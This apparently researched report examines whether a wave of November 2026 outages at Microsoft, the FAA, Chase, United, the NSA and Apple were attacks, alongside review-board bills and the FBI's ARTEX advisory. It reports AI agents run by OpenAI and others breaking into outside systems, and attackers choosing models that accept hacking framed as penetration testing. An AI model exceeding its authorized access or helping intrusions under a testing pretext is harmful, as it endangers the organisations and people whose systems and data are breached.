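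Stanton (2026) reports in *What is ARTEX?* that Hakeem Jeffries had said on Tuesday it was "too premature to know" without a high-level briefing for the "gang of eight". Jeffries is one of these eight congressional leaders, with whom presidents share the most sensitive intelligence. If the administration had secret evidence against an attack, it apparently hadn't shown it to him five days after Microsoft's email failed. He wanted the White House to send officials to explain themselves to both chambers, according to LoBianco (2026) in *Jeffries seeks Hill briefing on security concerns*. Josh Hawley, who was much readier to suspect an attack, also wanted Congress briefed, Saul (2026) reports in *Hawley calls for Congress to be briefed on outages affecting consumers*.

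The complaint continued after the hearing. On 24 November, Vasant Dhar, the New York University professor who thought nobody had given a full explanation, told ABC News that information was still coming out in "dribs and drabs".

*Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Nicole Perlroth, a former *New York Times* cybersecurity reporter, wrote on X on 17 November that "we need far more analysis of why so much is breaking at once". But she added that what she was hearing did not contradict the official message that most of the trouble came from "screwy updates". Her milder position is easier to defend than Wiswesser's, because more analysis could be needed even if there was no attacker.

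### Why an early denial might be wrong

Intruders can go unnoticed for a long time. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, but OpenAI, which was running the agents, didn't learn of it until August, about two months later, according to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI then waited until 10 September to tell his government, by emailing a general inbox.

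Microsoft has missed an intruder too. In 2023, hackers linked to China got into the email accounts of senior US officials. A federal review later found that Microsoft had failed to detect the theft of its "cryptographic crown jewels" and had relied on a customer to notice, as Rosenzweig (2026) recalls in *Quo iisti CSRB?*

But these intrusions didn't take any service down. Wiswesser himself said that Chinese and Russian intelligence get in, stay hidden and keep their access. That kind of intruder would cause an outage only by mistake, or after deciding that sabotage was worth losing the access. An outage also makes engineers search the failed machines, which they had less reason to do during the intrusions that went unnoticed for months.

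An attacker can also cause a failure that looks like a fault. The headline on an article by Brest (2026), *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions*, reads "Outage or attack? In the moment, they can look the same." Suppose someone steals an engineer's password, signs in to a router and changes one setting. The records would show an authorized employee making a routine change, and the network would fail just as it would after an honest mistake. Investigators might discover the deception only by asking the engineer.

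One precedent is the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. In October 2026, the Pentagon was investigating a suspected cyberattack behind something as ordinary as freezer failures on military bases, according to headlines on the news site Nextgov. But Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment they were attacking, and anyone disguising attacks on Microsoft, the FAA and Chase would have needed such knowledge of three very different systems.

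The people responsible for the failures often provided the explanations for them. The FAA investigated the ground stop with L3Harris, the contractor that had been installing the router. Microsoft wrote its own report. The NSA blamed routine maintenance in a brief statement that didn't say what had gone wrong. Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, called such accounts "self-serving explanations", though he acknowledged they might be accurate.

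This complaint is partly overstated, because the FBI's cyber teams also took part. But Christopher Raia, the bureau's deputy director, gave Congress their conclusion without the evidence behind it. Clayton likewise said the official finding followed "a great deal of diligence", which outsiders cannot judge.

Separate investigations also make a coordinated attack harder to spot, because spotting one requires comparing records from several victims. Engineers at Microsoft, Chase and the FAA can't see one another's records. The FBI or the intelligence agencies could compare them and may have done so, but by early December no federal agency had published an account that examined the failures together.

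### The empty review board

Until January 2025, the United States had a body that might have written one, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its first members, drawn from government and industry, joined in February 2022. The board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and publishes its findings so that others can avoid the same mistakes.

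The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members at the start of Trump's second term, saying it wanted to cut costs. They were partway through a review of Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against US telephone companies that investigators had linked to China. The department has not announced new members. Four Democratic senators asked it to restore the board, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted the board's structure reviewed first, because he saw no safeguard against conflicts of interest. His concern was fair, because members could end up judging their employers' competitors.

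Lauren Zabierek, who used to work at CISA, told Hanson that software has "no standing equivalent" to the investigation that follows a plane crash. She pointed out that faulty updates and configuration mistakes can do harm without an attacker. Robert Silvers, the board's former chair, also argued that independent reviews were needed more than ever, although he spoke mainly about AI making cyberattacks faster and more severe.

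Even with a full membership, the board might not have helped much in November. It couldn't issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies to cooperate. Only the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of CISA could assign it a case. Trump had shrugged off the Chase outage, Homeland Security Secretary Mullin was already 98 percent sure there had been no attack, and CISA had no confirmed director.

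The board's charter would probably have let it examine an accident. It covered "significant cyber incidents", which a 2016 presidential directive defines by the harm they do, including harm to a system's availability. But the board completed only three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$, and the theft of US officials' email from Microsoft. It still had members during the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 but never published a review of that outage, so it might not have reviewed the November 2026 outages either.

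A board would also have been slow. Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that investigations of plane crashes can take years. No board could have settled the question by the hearing on 18 November, though one might have corrected the official account later if it was wrong.

The other offices that could have pulled the evidence together were short-staffed or changing leaders. CISA had lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its workforce, in the first half of 2025, according to Tangermann's *Evidence Is Growing That the Massive Tech Outages Are Trump's Fault* (2026). The White House replaced its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the day after the hearing, according to Scripps News' *White House replaces Sean Cairncross as national cyber director amid widespread outages* (2026).

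### The bills to create a new board

The administration could easily empty the old board because the board rested on an executive order. In April 2023, under Biden, the Department of Homeland Security drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, which would have written the board into law, but Congress never passed it.

Two newer proposals would create a different board. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on 17 November, the day Apple's services and the NSA's network failed. The bill would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to "determine root causes" and recommend ways to prevent similar incidents. Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies, according to *Bipartisan bill would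 create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Placing the board inside CISA would give it technical experts to consult, but would also put it in a department whose secretary had publicly vouched for the official account. Creating the board by an act of Congress would at least make it harder to abolish.

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed a more independent body in September, after AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies broke into outside systems. Markey argued that the public could not rely on "companies with little incentive to disclose their failures". Johnson reports that the president would appoint the five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, and that no more than three could come from one party. The body could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers and forensic experts. It would not assign legal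 fault, which might make companies more willing to talk.

Markey's board would have the power that the old one lacked, but a narrower remit. It would investigate hacks led by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, including attempts that narrowly failed. It would not cover accidental outages. To investigate the November failures, the board would first need some reason to think that an AI agent had caused them, which is one of the things people wanted an investigation to find out. The ROOT CAUSE Act seems a better fit for a week when nobody was sure whether there had been an attack.

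Both bills are in committee. If they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, they must be reintroduced in the next one, where Silvers hopes the idea will get more attention.

### How good the grounds for an early denial were

The main reply to Wiswesser is that engineers can sometimes learn the cause of an outage within a day. They can examine a failed server without searching the whole company for spies, and if they find a defect that accounts for the failure, they have little reason to suspect an attack.

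The best example is Microsoft, where executive Charles Lamanna wrote on the second day of the outage that it "was not a cyberattack or an issue caused by AI tooling". Outsiders couldn't check this until the company published its preliminary report on the July defect. To cause the same outage, an attacker would have had to plant that defect in Microsoft's code and then wait for heavy traffic to coincide with planned maintenance, which is possible but would be a strange method of attack.

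The FAA's denial had weaker support when officials first made it, because they didn't yet know the cause. Senators were still pressing Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy about the root cause on 2 December, according to News From The States' *US Senate panel knocks Transportation secretary after November flight freeze* (2026). The NSA's explanation may be correct, but outsiders can't test it because the agency's network is classified. Wiswesser's objection is therefore much stronger for some of the six systems than for others.

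It also confuses whether an attacker caused a particular outage with whether an intruder is hiding somewhere in the organization's network. Finding the fault can largely answer the first question, but no search can completely rule out a hidden intruder. On 24 November, an anonymous source told the Associated Press that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system, as reported in Scripps News' *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (2026). This doesn't contradict the officials, who had told Congress only about the outages. Their denials didn't mean that government networks were free of intruders.

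Wiswesser tells companies that "the most dangerous hack is the one you haven't found yet". This is good advice for security teams because it keeps them looking. It is less useful for deciding what happened in November, since it would be just as true if nothing had failed. If any network, working or broken, might hide an intruder, no finding could ever justify ruling out an attack. Perlroth's request is more reasonable because someone could meet it, for instance by giving outside investigators the records from all the failed systems and publishing their findings.

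Officials couldn't have stayed silent until then. Tangermann notes that shoppers were panic-buying at Costco, and weeks of silence about hackers would probably not have calmed them. But officials could have said which faults they had found, which failures they still couldn't explain, and that they had seen no sign of an attacker so far. Raia came close to this when he told Congress that the FBI had found no sign of an attack but would keep investigating.

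## What was found in each failed system

By early December, Microsoft and the FAA had explained step by step how their systems failed. Chase, United Airlines, the NSA and Apple gave much shorter explanations in the days after their outages, and Chase's amounted to two words. An attack is therefore much easier to rule out in some of these cases than in others.

### Microsoft

When someone opens Outlook, their request goes first to a gateway, a server that works out which computer stores the mailbox and passes the request on to it. If the gateways stop answering, people can't reach their email, even though every message is still there.

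Microsoft found that a dormant Windows defect made a gateway stop responding under enough load, as happened on 12 November. The defect was specific to the way Exchange Online sets up Windows and wasn't in the standard version. That fits Reuters' finding that organizations running Microsoft's software on their own servers had fewer problems.

The July fix to the gateways introduced the defect, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). The defect did no harm until three conditions coincided: planned maintenance had taken some servers out of use, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its peak.

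An automatic safeguard spread the failure. When a gateway stops responding, the service sends that gateway's traffic to the others, so customers normally notice nothing. But the extra traffic can overload them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten gateways share 800 requests a second and each freezes if it receives more than 100. With all ten running, each handles 80. With two off for maintenance, each handles 100, its limit. If one more fails, the remaining seven receive about 114 each and all freeze. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft calling this a "cascading failure".

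The outage began at 16:20 GMT, about an hour earlier than the first news reports suggested, and affected customers for just under 24 hours, until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report. Microsoft then worked through a backlog of email and declared the incident over early on Saturday, which explains why some accounts give a longer duration.

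The failure lasted through the American night, after the peak traffic that set it off had passed. A frozen server doesn't necessarily recover when traffic falls, and a server that restarts faces a queue of email programs that have been retrying for hours. Engineers probably had to bring back a lot of capacity at once to keep the first few servers from freezing again.

Microsoft's account changed during the investigation. In an early version, which Deutscher cites, Microsoft blamed two bugs, one of which had appeared only the day before. By 16 November, it was describing three problems that had coincided, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). In its final report of 20 November, it blamed one defect and treated the other factors as ordinary conditions. The second bug in the early version may have been the change to Teams traffic, though Microsoft later counted that as normal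 operation. All three versions include a problem that had gone unnoticed for months, and engineers who were still working out the details would be expected to make revisions like these.

#### How Microsoft could tell it was not a denial-of-service attack

A denial-of-service attack also usually makes servers stop responding under load. Microsoft believes this was not an attack mainly because it could account for the load. It had sent the Teams traffic to the gateways itself, and North American use peaks every working day. Microsoft also found that the three conditions together were within the range its gateways normally handle. A flood big enough to bring down healthy gateways would have been far outside that range.

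Traffic logs can also help distinguish a real failure from an attack. After a real failure, most of the extra traffic should come from customers' own apps trying to reconnect. In an attack, much of it should come from sources other than customers, and it should start before the servers fail.

The defect complicates the argument because it reduced the amount of traffic needed to bring the gateways down. If they were already close to their limit, a small flood of traffic might have been enough, and it would have been hard to notice among hundreds of millions of users. Companies that measure internet traffic from the outside could miss it too, so the best evidence would be in Microsoft's own logs. But an attacker would have had to know about a defect that Microsoft hadn't found, or pick exactly the right hour by luck, and the three conditions explain the failure without an attacker.

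Other kinds of attack are easier to rule out. Criminals who lock or destroy files leave damage, but Office Watch reported that no email was lost and that customers had nothing to repair on their own computers. Later evidence has been consistent with Charles Lamanna's denial on the second day of the outage.

The July change to the gateway was called a fix, which could mean either a security patch or an ordinary repair.

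### The FAA

The FAA depends on a telecommunications network that carries radar and radio signals from remote sites to the centers where controllers work. L3Harris owns and maintains the network, and has been replacing its copper wires with fiber-optic lines. Where old and new sections meet, technicians install a device that turns the continuous signal of an old telephone-style line into the small packets of data that modern networks use. Officials call this device a router, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells it under the Juniper name, disputes that and calls it a "circuit to packet" device.

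#### How the installation went wrong

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the trouble began three weeks before the ground stop. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install one of these devices at El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that the main fiber line had a fault. The fault made the connection unstable, so the device couldn't configure itself properly, but the technician forced the change through anyway. Bedford said this set off a cascade on the backup copper line and created "a firestorm" of signals.

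The new device was flooding older equipment with connection attempts. A second device, at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, was behaving similarly, according to NewsTalk 1320 KWHN's *FAA Ground Stop Blamed On Router Incompatibility* (2026). *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the new routers kept working, but Cisco machines dating from 2001 could not handle the flood.

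Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centers that direct high-altitude traffic then began to see radar and communications signals come and go, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026). The trouble affected both their primary and backup lines. A backup line protects well against a cut cable but helps little if the same flood reaches both lines. Controllers can't safely separate planes on a radar picture that keeps disappearing, so the FAA stopped departures.

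Engineers stabilized the network by blocking El Dorado and Amarillo. They then turned off the same function on more than 60 other routers as a precaution. The success of the two blocks is some of the week's best evidence against a distributed attack, because cutting off one site in Arkansas and another in Texas would not have stopped a flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked machines around the world.

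#### Why it had not happened before

Officials said technicians had installed these devices at least 68 times without problems, so the device alone can't explain the failure. HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, blamed the configuration and not the product (Burke, 2026, *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*). He said someone had enabled multicasting, which sends a message to many recipients at once, although this job didn't need it.

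Multicasting would help explain how one small site could disturb 17 centers. A device that sends each connection attempt to 50 recipients instead of one turns 1,000 attempts into 50,000 messages. But if multicasting is the function that engineers later turned off on the other routers, those routers had used it for some time without trouble, so something else must have set off the flood at El Dorado. The faulty line and the forced installation are the obvious candidates.

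The failure in Amarillo is harder to explain. Technicians had installed the device there a few weeks earlier, and Bedford's account of the faulty fiber line covers only El Dorado. The flood from El Dorado may have triggered the Amarillo device, since two devices with the same setting can respond to each other's messages repeatedly. This is only a guess, but it would explain why both malfunctioned on the same afternoon.

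#### The argument over blame

The organizations involved agree that messages flooded the network but disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris (2026) announced on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible, and that the switch from copper to fiber had made the problem worse. On 1 December, Bedford told Congress that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation", according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). On 2 December, Duffy blamed L3Harris before a Senate committee. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that his department had asked its inspector general to investigate the company. Duffy also conceded that poor monitoring of the network had contributed, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

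These competing accounts could all be true. A faulty line and a forced installation could have started the flood, and an incompatibility could explain why the older equipment couldn't handle it. If the ground stop required all three, each could reasonably be called the root cause. Which one investigators choose will matter a great deal to L3Harris, because it would be responsible for a bad installation but only partly responsible for an incompatibility.

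Accounts differ on which machine needs fixing. L3Harris has asked "the router manufacturer" to change its software, and the Associated Press took this to mean the maker of the new devices. But according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, HPE replied that its device "did not fail" and that it doesn't make the router in question. That seems to leave the older type of router. If those are the Cisco machines that Duffy said went "out of commission in 2006", it would be strange to ask for new software for them.

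Politics also affected how officials explained the failure. The administration had been seeking $30 billion for air traffic control before the ground stop and raised the figure to $50 billion afterwards. Duffy therefore had a reason to stress the age of the Cisco equipment. Democrats were suspicious, and every Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee pressed him for the root cause (*Commerce Committee Democrats Demand Clear & Fact-Based Answers From DOT, FAA*, 2026). This is a good reason to be careful about how officials divided the blame between old machines and the contractor. It isn't evidence of an attack, because an attack could have justified more money equally well.

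#### How well the evidence excludes an attack

Officials began denying an attack before they had much of an explanation. On the evening of the ground stop, they blamed "overloaded" systems (Funk and Weissert, 2026, *Trump administration blames ‘overloaded’ systems for ground stop*), but a denial-of-service attack would also overload systems. By the early hours of Saturday, officials had told reporters they had no evidence of hacking, while the FBI was reportedly looking into an update (Kovacs, 2026, *No Signs of Hacking in FAA Ground Stop*). Later that day, Duffy pointed to L3Harris's work at a remote site (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*).

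*FAA Stops Installation of HPE Juniper Routers* (Burke and Narcisi, 2026) cites a source close to the incident who said on 17 November that nobody had yet established that the new device had malfunctioned, or that flooding from it was the root cause. Bedford gave his detailed account two weeks later. The denial turned out to have good support, but most of it came after officials had made the denial.

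The evidence now rules out an ordinary denial-of-service attack from outside, because the traffic came from two known sites inside the network. Tampering is a little harder to rule out, since an intruder might have changed a setting on the device or a technician might have sabotaged it. But the flood started shortly after a known person switched on a known machine, and the failed attempt in October helps explain why a frustrated technician would force the installation through. Officials described the technician as an Air Force veteran who had done this work many times, which suggests they didn't suspect sabotage, though it doesn't prove the technician was honest. Anyone looking further for sabotage could reasonably start with the fault in the fiber line, although such lines develop faults for many ordinary reasons.

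Several organizations with competing interests had a chance to find tampering. *FAA ground stop* (Kite, 2026) reports that the FAA and L3Harris were testing the Texas and Arkansas routers by 15 November, with help from Juniper, Cisco and the FBI. L3Harris examined one of the old machines in its own laboratory in Florida, but FAA staff were on site. HPE and L3Harris have publicly blamed each other's work. Evidence of a hacker would have helped both companies, but neither has claimed to have any.

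Early reports mentioned a possible software update, but no security patch appears in the later accounts.

### Chase and the other banks

Chase attributed its trouble on 16 November to a "software bug". The phrase doesn't identify which program had the bug, when the bug was introduced or why it caused trouble that Monday. A security patch or a new feature can introduce a bug, which can then lie dormant for months, as Microsoft's did.

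The spread to other banks is easier to explain, because a payment between two banks needs both of them to respond. If a Wells Fargo customer sends $50 to a friend at Chase and Chase doesn't respond, the payment hangs and the customer sees a delay in the Wells Fargo app. Thousands of hanging payments can also tie up connections that a bank needs for other work, such as showing balances. This might be why some Wells Fargo customers couldn't get to their money at all, though Chase's failure explains late transfers much better than it explains accounts that wouldn't open.

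ABC News described Chase's trouble as the trigger for the payment delays at other banks, so there is no need to suppose that hackers struck several banks. The delays elsewhere are weak evidence about what caused Chase's trouble, because an attack on Chase would have delayed other banks' payments in the same way.

Mullin had all but ruled out a cyberattack by Monday night, and Clayton told CNBC on Tuesday that officials had "looked very closely" at the outages and ruled out cyberattacks, Deutscher reports. Neither runs Chase's computers, so both presumably relied on what the bank had found or shown investigators.

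If Chase found a bug that accounts for the outage, that would rule out a denial-of-service attack and ransomware. But outsiders have to take the bank's word for it, because its two-word explanation gives them no details to check. Microsoft gave enough detail for them to at least ask whether the defect, the maintenance and the traffic fit together.

A security patch may well have been involved, as the Washington Sun's unnamed sources and Senator Warner's spokesperson said. Chase could settle the question by giving the date the bug entered its software and the reason for that change.

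### United Airlines

United said a technical problem, not hackers, took down its pilots' applications. Since crew messaging and the system for a plane's final weight both failed, the fault was probably in something they share, such as a database or the service that signs pilots in.

Deutscher reports that the applications were back after 30 minutes. That makes ransomware very unlikely, because an airline usually needs days to rebuild its systems after such an attack. Half an hour is about how long it takes to notice a bad change and undo it, but a brief denial-of-service attack could also last that long, so the timing alone doesn't exclude one.

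United's explanation leaves open whether a patch was to blame. Airlines don't normally publish engineering reports about such brief disruptions. Few people outside the company would have asked for a report if United's system had been the only one to fail that month.

### The NSA

An ordinary denial-of-service attack could hardly reach NSANet, the NSA's classified network. Such attacks send requests from machines on the public internet, such as hijacked home routers. Those machines can reach Chase, but agencies keep classified networks separate from the public internet.

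The remaining possibilities are an insider or an intruder who had somehow crossed the gap. Neither is impossible, but a spy in either position would have had good reason to avoid causing an outage that the agency's own experts would investigate.

Clayton blamed maintenance related to the programming language PHP. PHP mostly runs websites, so it isn't obvious how work on it could take down a network. NSA staff may use internal web pages to sign in or reach their files. If those pages ran on PHP and stopped working after an update, the network would seem to be down even though its cables and routers were fine. This would also fit the source's description of the network as working on and off.

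The disruption to the classified network is the clearest case for the patch explanation, because PHP was known to need urgent security fixes. It is also the hardest case for outsiders to check, because the network is classified. Officials told NBC that an attack had not caused the disruption, but Deutscher notes that they did not say what had caused it or how long it lasted.

### Apple

Apple announced on the day of its outage that "an internal update" had caused it, and that many of its systems were working again. This was more specific than reporting a technical fault, because Apple was claiming to know which change had caused the outage.

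Engineers can often test within minutes whether an update caused an outage. If services fail just after the update and return once it is reversed, the update is almost certainly responsible. Engineers can confirm this by installing the same update on a test system and reproducing the failure. Apple's statement doesn't describe any such test, but its services recovered within hours, as one would expect if its engineers had found the right change.

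One update could also explain why Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store failed together. They do very different jobs, but all three have to identify the customer. A mistake in a shared sign-in system, for example, could stop someone from paying for coffee and opening a photo at the same time.

If Apple is right about the update, a denial-of-service attack didn't cause the outage, but an intruder could still have tampered with the update before Apple installed it. This is unlikely, because an intruder with that much access could do far more valuable things than interrupt the App Store for a morning, but Apple's statement doesn't address it. Apple also didn't say whether the update was a security patch, a new feature or a change of settings, so people who attribute the outage to the rush to patch are making an assumption.

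### How the cases compare

The FAA's case against an outside attack is probably stronger than Microsoft's, even though the root cause of the FAA's failure is less settled. Microsoft gave the most detailed explanation, and its account is more consistent, partly because one company wrote it. The FAA's account contains many disagreements, but it has had the toughest scrutiny. The people disagreeing had access to the equipment and good reasons to expose one another's mistakes, and they all describe a flood that started inside the network.

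Outsiders mostly have to take the explanations in the other four cases on trust. Apple named a type of event that its engineers could easily have confirmed, and Clayton named the software involved at the NSA. Chase and United described only the general kind of problem, so an outsider who doubts their explanations has little to examine. That doesn't make an attack on either company likely, since companies routinely say little about ordinary faults.

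| System | Stated cause | Published evidence | Who checked it | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Defect from a July fix, exposed by maintenance, Teams traffic and peak use | Preliminary report, then a 15-page final report | Microsoft; the FBI took part in the wider investigations | Whether outside traffic data would support its account |
| FAA | Flood of messages after a bad router installation | Congressional testimony; FAA and L3Harris statements | FAA, L3Harris, Juniper, Cisco and the FBI | The fiber fault, the Amarillo device and which router needs new software |
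| Chase | "Software bug" | Brief company statement | Chase; officials said they had looked closely | Which software failed, and whether a patch was involved |
| United | Technical problem | Brief company statement | United | What the failed applications had in common |
| NSA | Maintenance related to PHP | Brief agency statement; Clayton's explanation | US officials, in secret | How work on PHP disrupted the network, and for how long |
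| Apple | "Internal update" | Brief company statement | Apple | What the update changed, and whether it was a security patch |

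## Whether the FBI's ARTEX warning was connected

On 13 November, the day of the ground stop, the FBI published an advisory about ARTEX, an AI tool that hackers were using to break into organizations around the world. Many people first heard of it the following Tuesday, while Apple's services and the NSA's network were failing and officials were denying that hackers were involved. Some of them took the advisory as an admission by the FBI that hackers were involved.

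### What ARTEX does

ARTEX automates penetration testing, in which companies pay security specialists to try to break into their systems and report the weaknesses they find. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and carry them out with little further help. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints much of the FBI's advisory, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*.

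ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to an outside one, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek. According to the FBI, attackers mostly chose Chinese models. They favored a family of DeepSeek models that was capable and cheap and had no visible safeguards against work presented as penetration testing.

A developer using the name "Autumn-27" released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates the release to August and reports that the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool. The developer said ARTEX was meant for authorized tests and withdrew it on 8 October, after reports of misuse. The withdrawal could achieve little, because other people had already copied and adapted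 the code, and a paid version was available.

By early November, the security firm Censys had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the control panels used to run the tool, exposed to the public internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count by The Hacker News of 8,427 exposed consoles, about nine in ten of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool. That count covers almost six months and may include many consoles that had since gone offline, so it doesn't show that use grew fivefold in November. Both figures count consoles rather than victims or attackers, and legitimate testers run ARTEX too. Both also miss any consoles that their owners hid.

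The FBI reported that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged, administrator-level access in under three hours. It singled out two campaigns. In one, attackers broke into financial institutions in South Korea and stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. The other was a supply-chain attack, which reaches organizations through a shared supplier. It targeted customers of the Cloud Backup service from ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers.

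It isn't clear how far the ConnectWise attackers got. On 17 November, *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) quoted the FBI as writing that the attack had "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customer accounts. The FBI text Hays Post printed two days later refers only to "attempted sign-ins". The FBI probably softened the wording, though neither article mentions a revision. Microsoft had said the attackers got into at least 2,250 customers' systems, but ConnectWise couldn't confirm the number.

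Other companies had been tracking ARTEX. Greig reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack. Amazon found China-linked groups using ARTEX to steal login credentials for AI services, then running their AI agents on the stolen accounts to find more credentials. Another group used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. All of these attackers wanted access, data or money.

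### Why the FBI wrote "super intelligence"

The FBI described ARTEX's programs as "super intelligence (SI) agents", which sounds much more frightening than the tool is. The term came from an executive order Trump signed on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents and communications, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

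Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, but ARTEX runs on models that anyone can use. Some agencies were also still writing "AI" instead in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Someone who hadn't followed the renaming could easily have thought the FBI was warning about a new and more powerful kind of machine.

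Fox News viewers who had heard Mullin pass on the theory about "the SI" on Monday night might well have taken the next day's FBI warning about SI as confirmation.

### How a four-day-old warning became news

Greig covered the advisory on the Friday it came out. The advisory reached a much larger audience on Tuesday 17 November, when the FBI's Dallas office shared it on X. According to Stanton, the post drew more than 5 million views and 12,000 reshares.

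Several websites then presented the warning as part of the week's crisis. The headline of Save Jersey's *FBI Issues Urgent Warning Over AI-Powered Cyberattacks* (2026) places it "Amid Wave of Nationwide Tech Disruptions". In *FBI Issues Global FLASH Advisory Warning About Cyberattacks Amid Widespread Outages*, on the right-wing site Gateway Pundit, Laila (2026) wrote that the FBI had issued the advisory on Tuesday, then listed the failures at the FAA, Microsoft, the banks and United Airlines.

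A user reposted that story on the conservative forum Free Republic. One reader complained, "Yesterday it WASN'T a cyber attack. Today IT'S a cyber attack." Another reader had linked to the FBI's original document within about five minutes of the repost, but the speculation continued.

Left-wing readers got a similar story. Raw Story's *'Seems like something': Questions swirl as FBI outage warning contradicts Trump officials* (2026) called the advisory an "outage warning", although its own summary describes break-ins and stolen data. The FBI's warning that hackers were breaking into networks did not contradict Mullin's denial that hackers had caused the outages.

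The article also collected reactions from X. The journalist Catherine Herridge wrote "Interesting Timing", and the activist Amy Siskind thought too much was happening for it to be a coincidence.

The FBI probably wrote most of the warning before any of the outages began. It published the warning only a day after Microsoft's email failed, but the warning described attacks going back to August and drew on several outside studies, so it would have taken time to prepare. The wrong date of Tuesday made a connection look more likely, because a warning issued then, after five days of failures, would look like a response to them.

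### What the FBI said about a link

The FBI responded on X that Tuesday, saying it had "released this advisory last week" because, with the end of the year approaching, Americans needed to guard against criminals and government-backed hackers who were using SI to carry out well-known kinds of attack "at machine speed". It added that it had "seen cyber actors use ARTEX" against organizations in many sectors around the world.

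The post corrected the date and gave a reason for the advisory, but it did not address the outages, so readers could not tell from it whether ARTEX had played a part in them. When Stanton asked the FBI for comment, a spokesperson pointed to the same post. The FBI may have thought the date was enough to end the speculation, or it may have been reluctant to rule anything out publicly while it was still investigating.

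That afternoon, an unnamed FBI official said in ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) that ARTEX didn't appear to have any connection to the problems at the NSA, Chase, the FAA or Microsoft. The official also saw no connection to the week's confirmed attack, in which hackers reached 178 organizations through the web software company Optimizely.

That is a direct denial, but a cautious one. ABC paraphrased the official, the word "appear" leaves room for later findings, and the list doesn't include Apple or United. The next day, Christopher Raia made a broader statement under his own name, testifying that the FBI had no indication of malicious activity in any of the incidents. That would include any attack using ARTEX.

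### Whether ARTEX could have caused the outages

The timing is weak evidence for a link because federal warnings about hackers were common that fall. gHale's article, for example, links to another recent one, about attacks on refrigeration systems. Suppose a prominent warning appears in half of ordinary weeks and in 80 percent of weeks when hackers are taking services down. Someone who put the chance of an attack at 10 percent should raise it to about 15 percent after learning of a warning. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would also produce a small change.

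The affected organizations' industries also seem to match, but the FBI listed so many industries that most large organizations with an outage would seem to fit. ARTEX users had attacked banks, governments and technology companies, and the November failures hit a bank, two government agencies and two technology companies. The FBI's list had ten industries, including defense, energy, healthcare, telecommunications and law.

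The documented ARTEX attacks involved break-ins and theft, and nobody has described a case in which attackers used the tool to shut down a bank's app or an air traffic network. This is weak evidence against a link, because someone with an administrator's powers can usually switch a system off as well as copy its files. The FBI also noted that ARTEX agents had shown they could modify the systems that deliver iPhone apps, not just read data. Attackers had had the tool for only about three months, and later users might want something other than theft.

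A break-in can also cause an outage without the attacker intending one. Greig links to a report that ConnectWise suspended its Cloud Backup service because of the attack, so at least one ARTEX campaign probably left customers without a service. ARTEX also produces a lot of traffic as it searches for weaknesses, which might overwhelm an old or fragile machine. Either of these is a more plausible way for ARTEX to cause an outage than a thief deliberately shutting down a bank.

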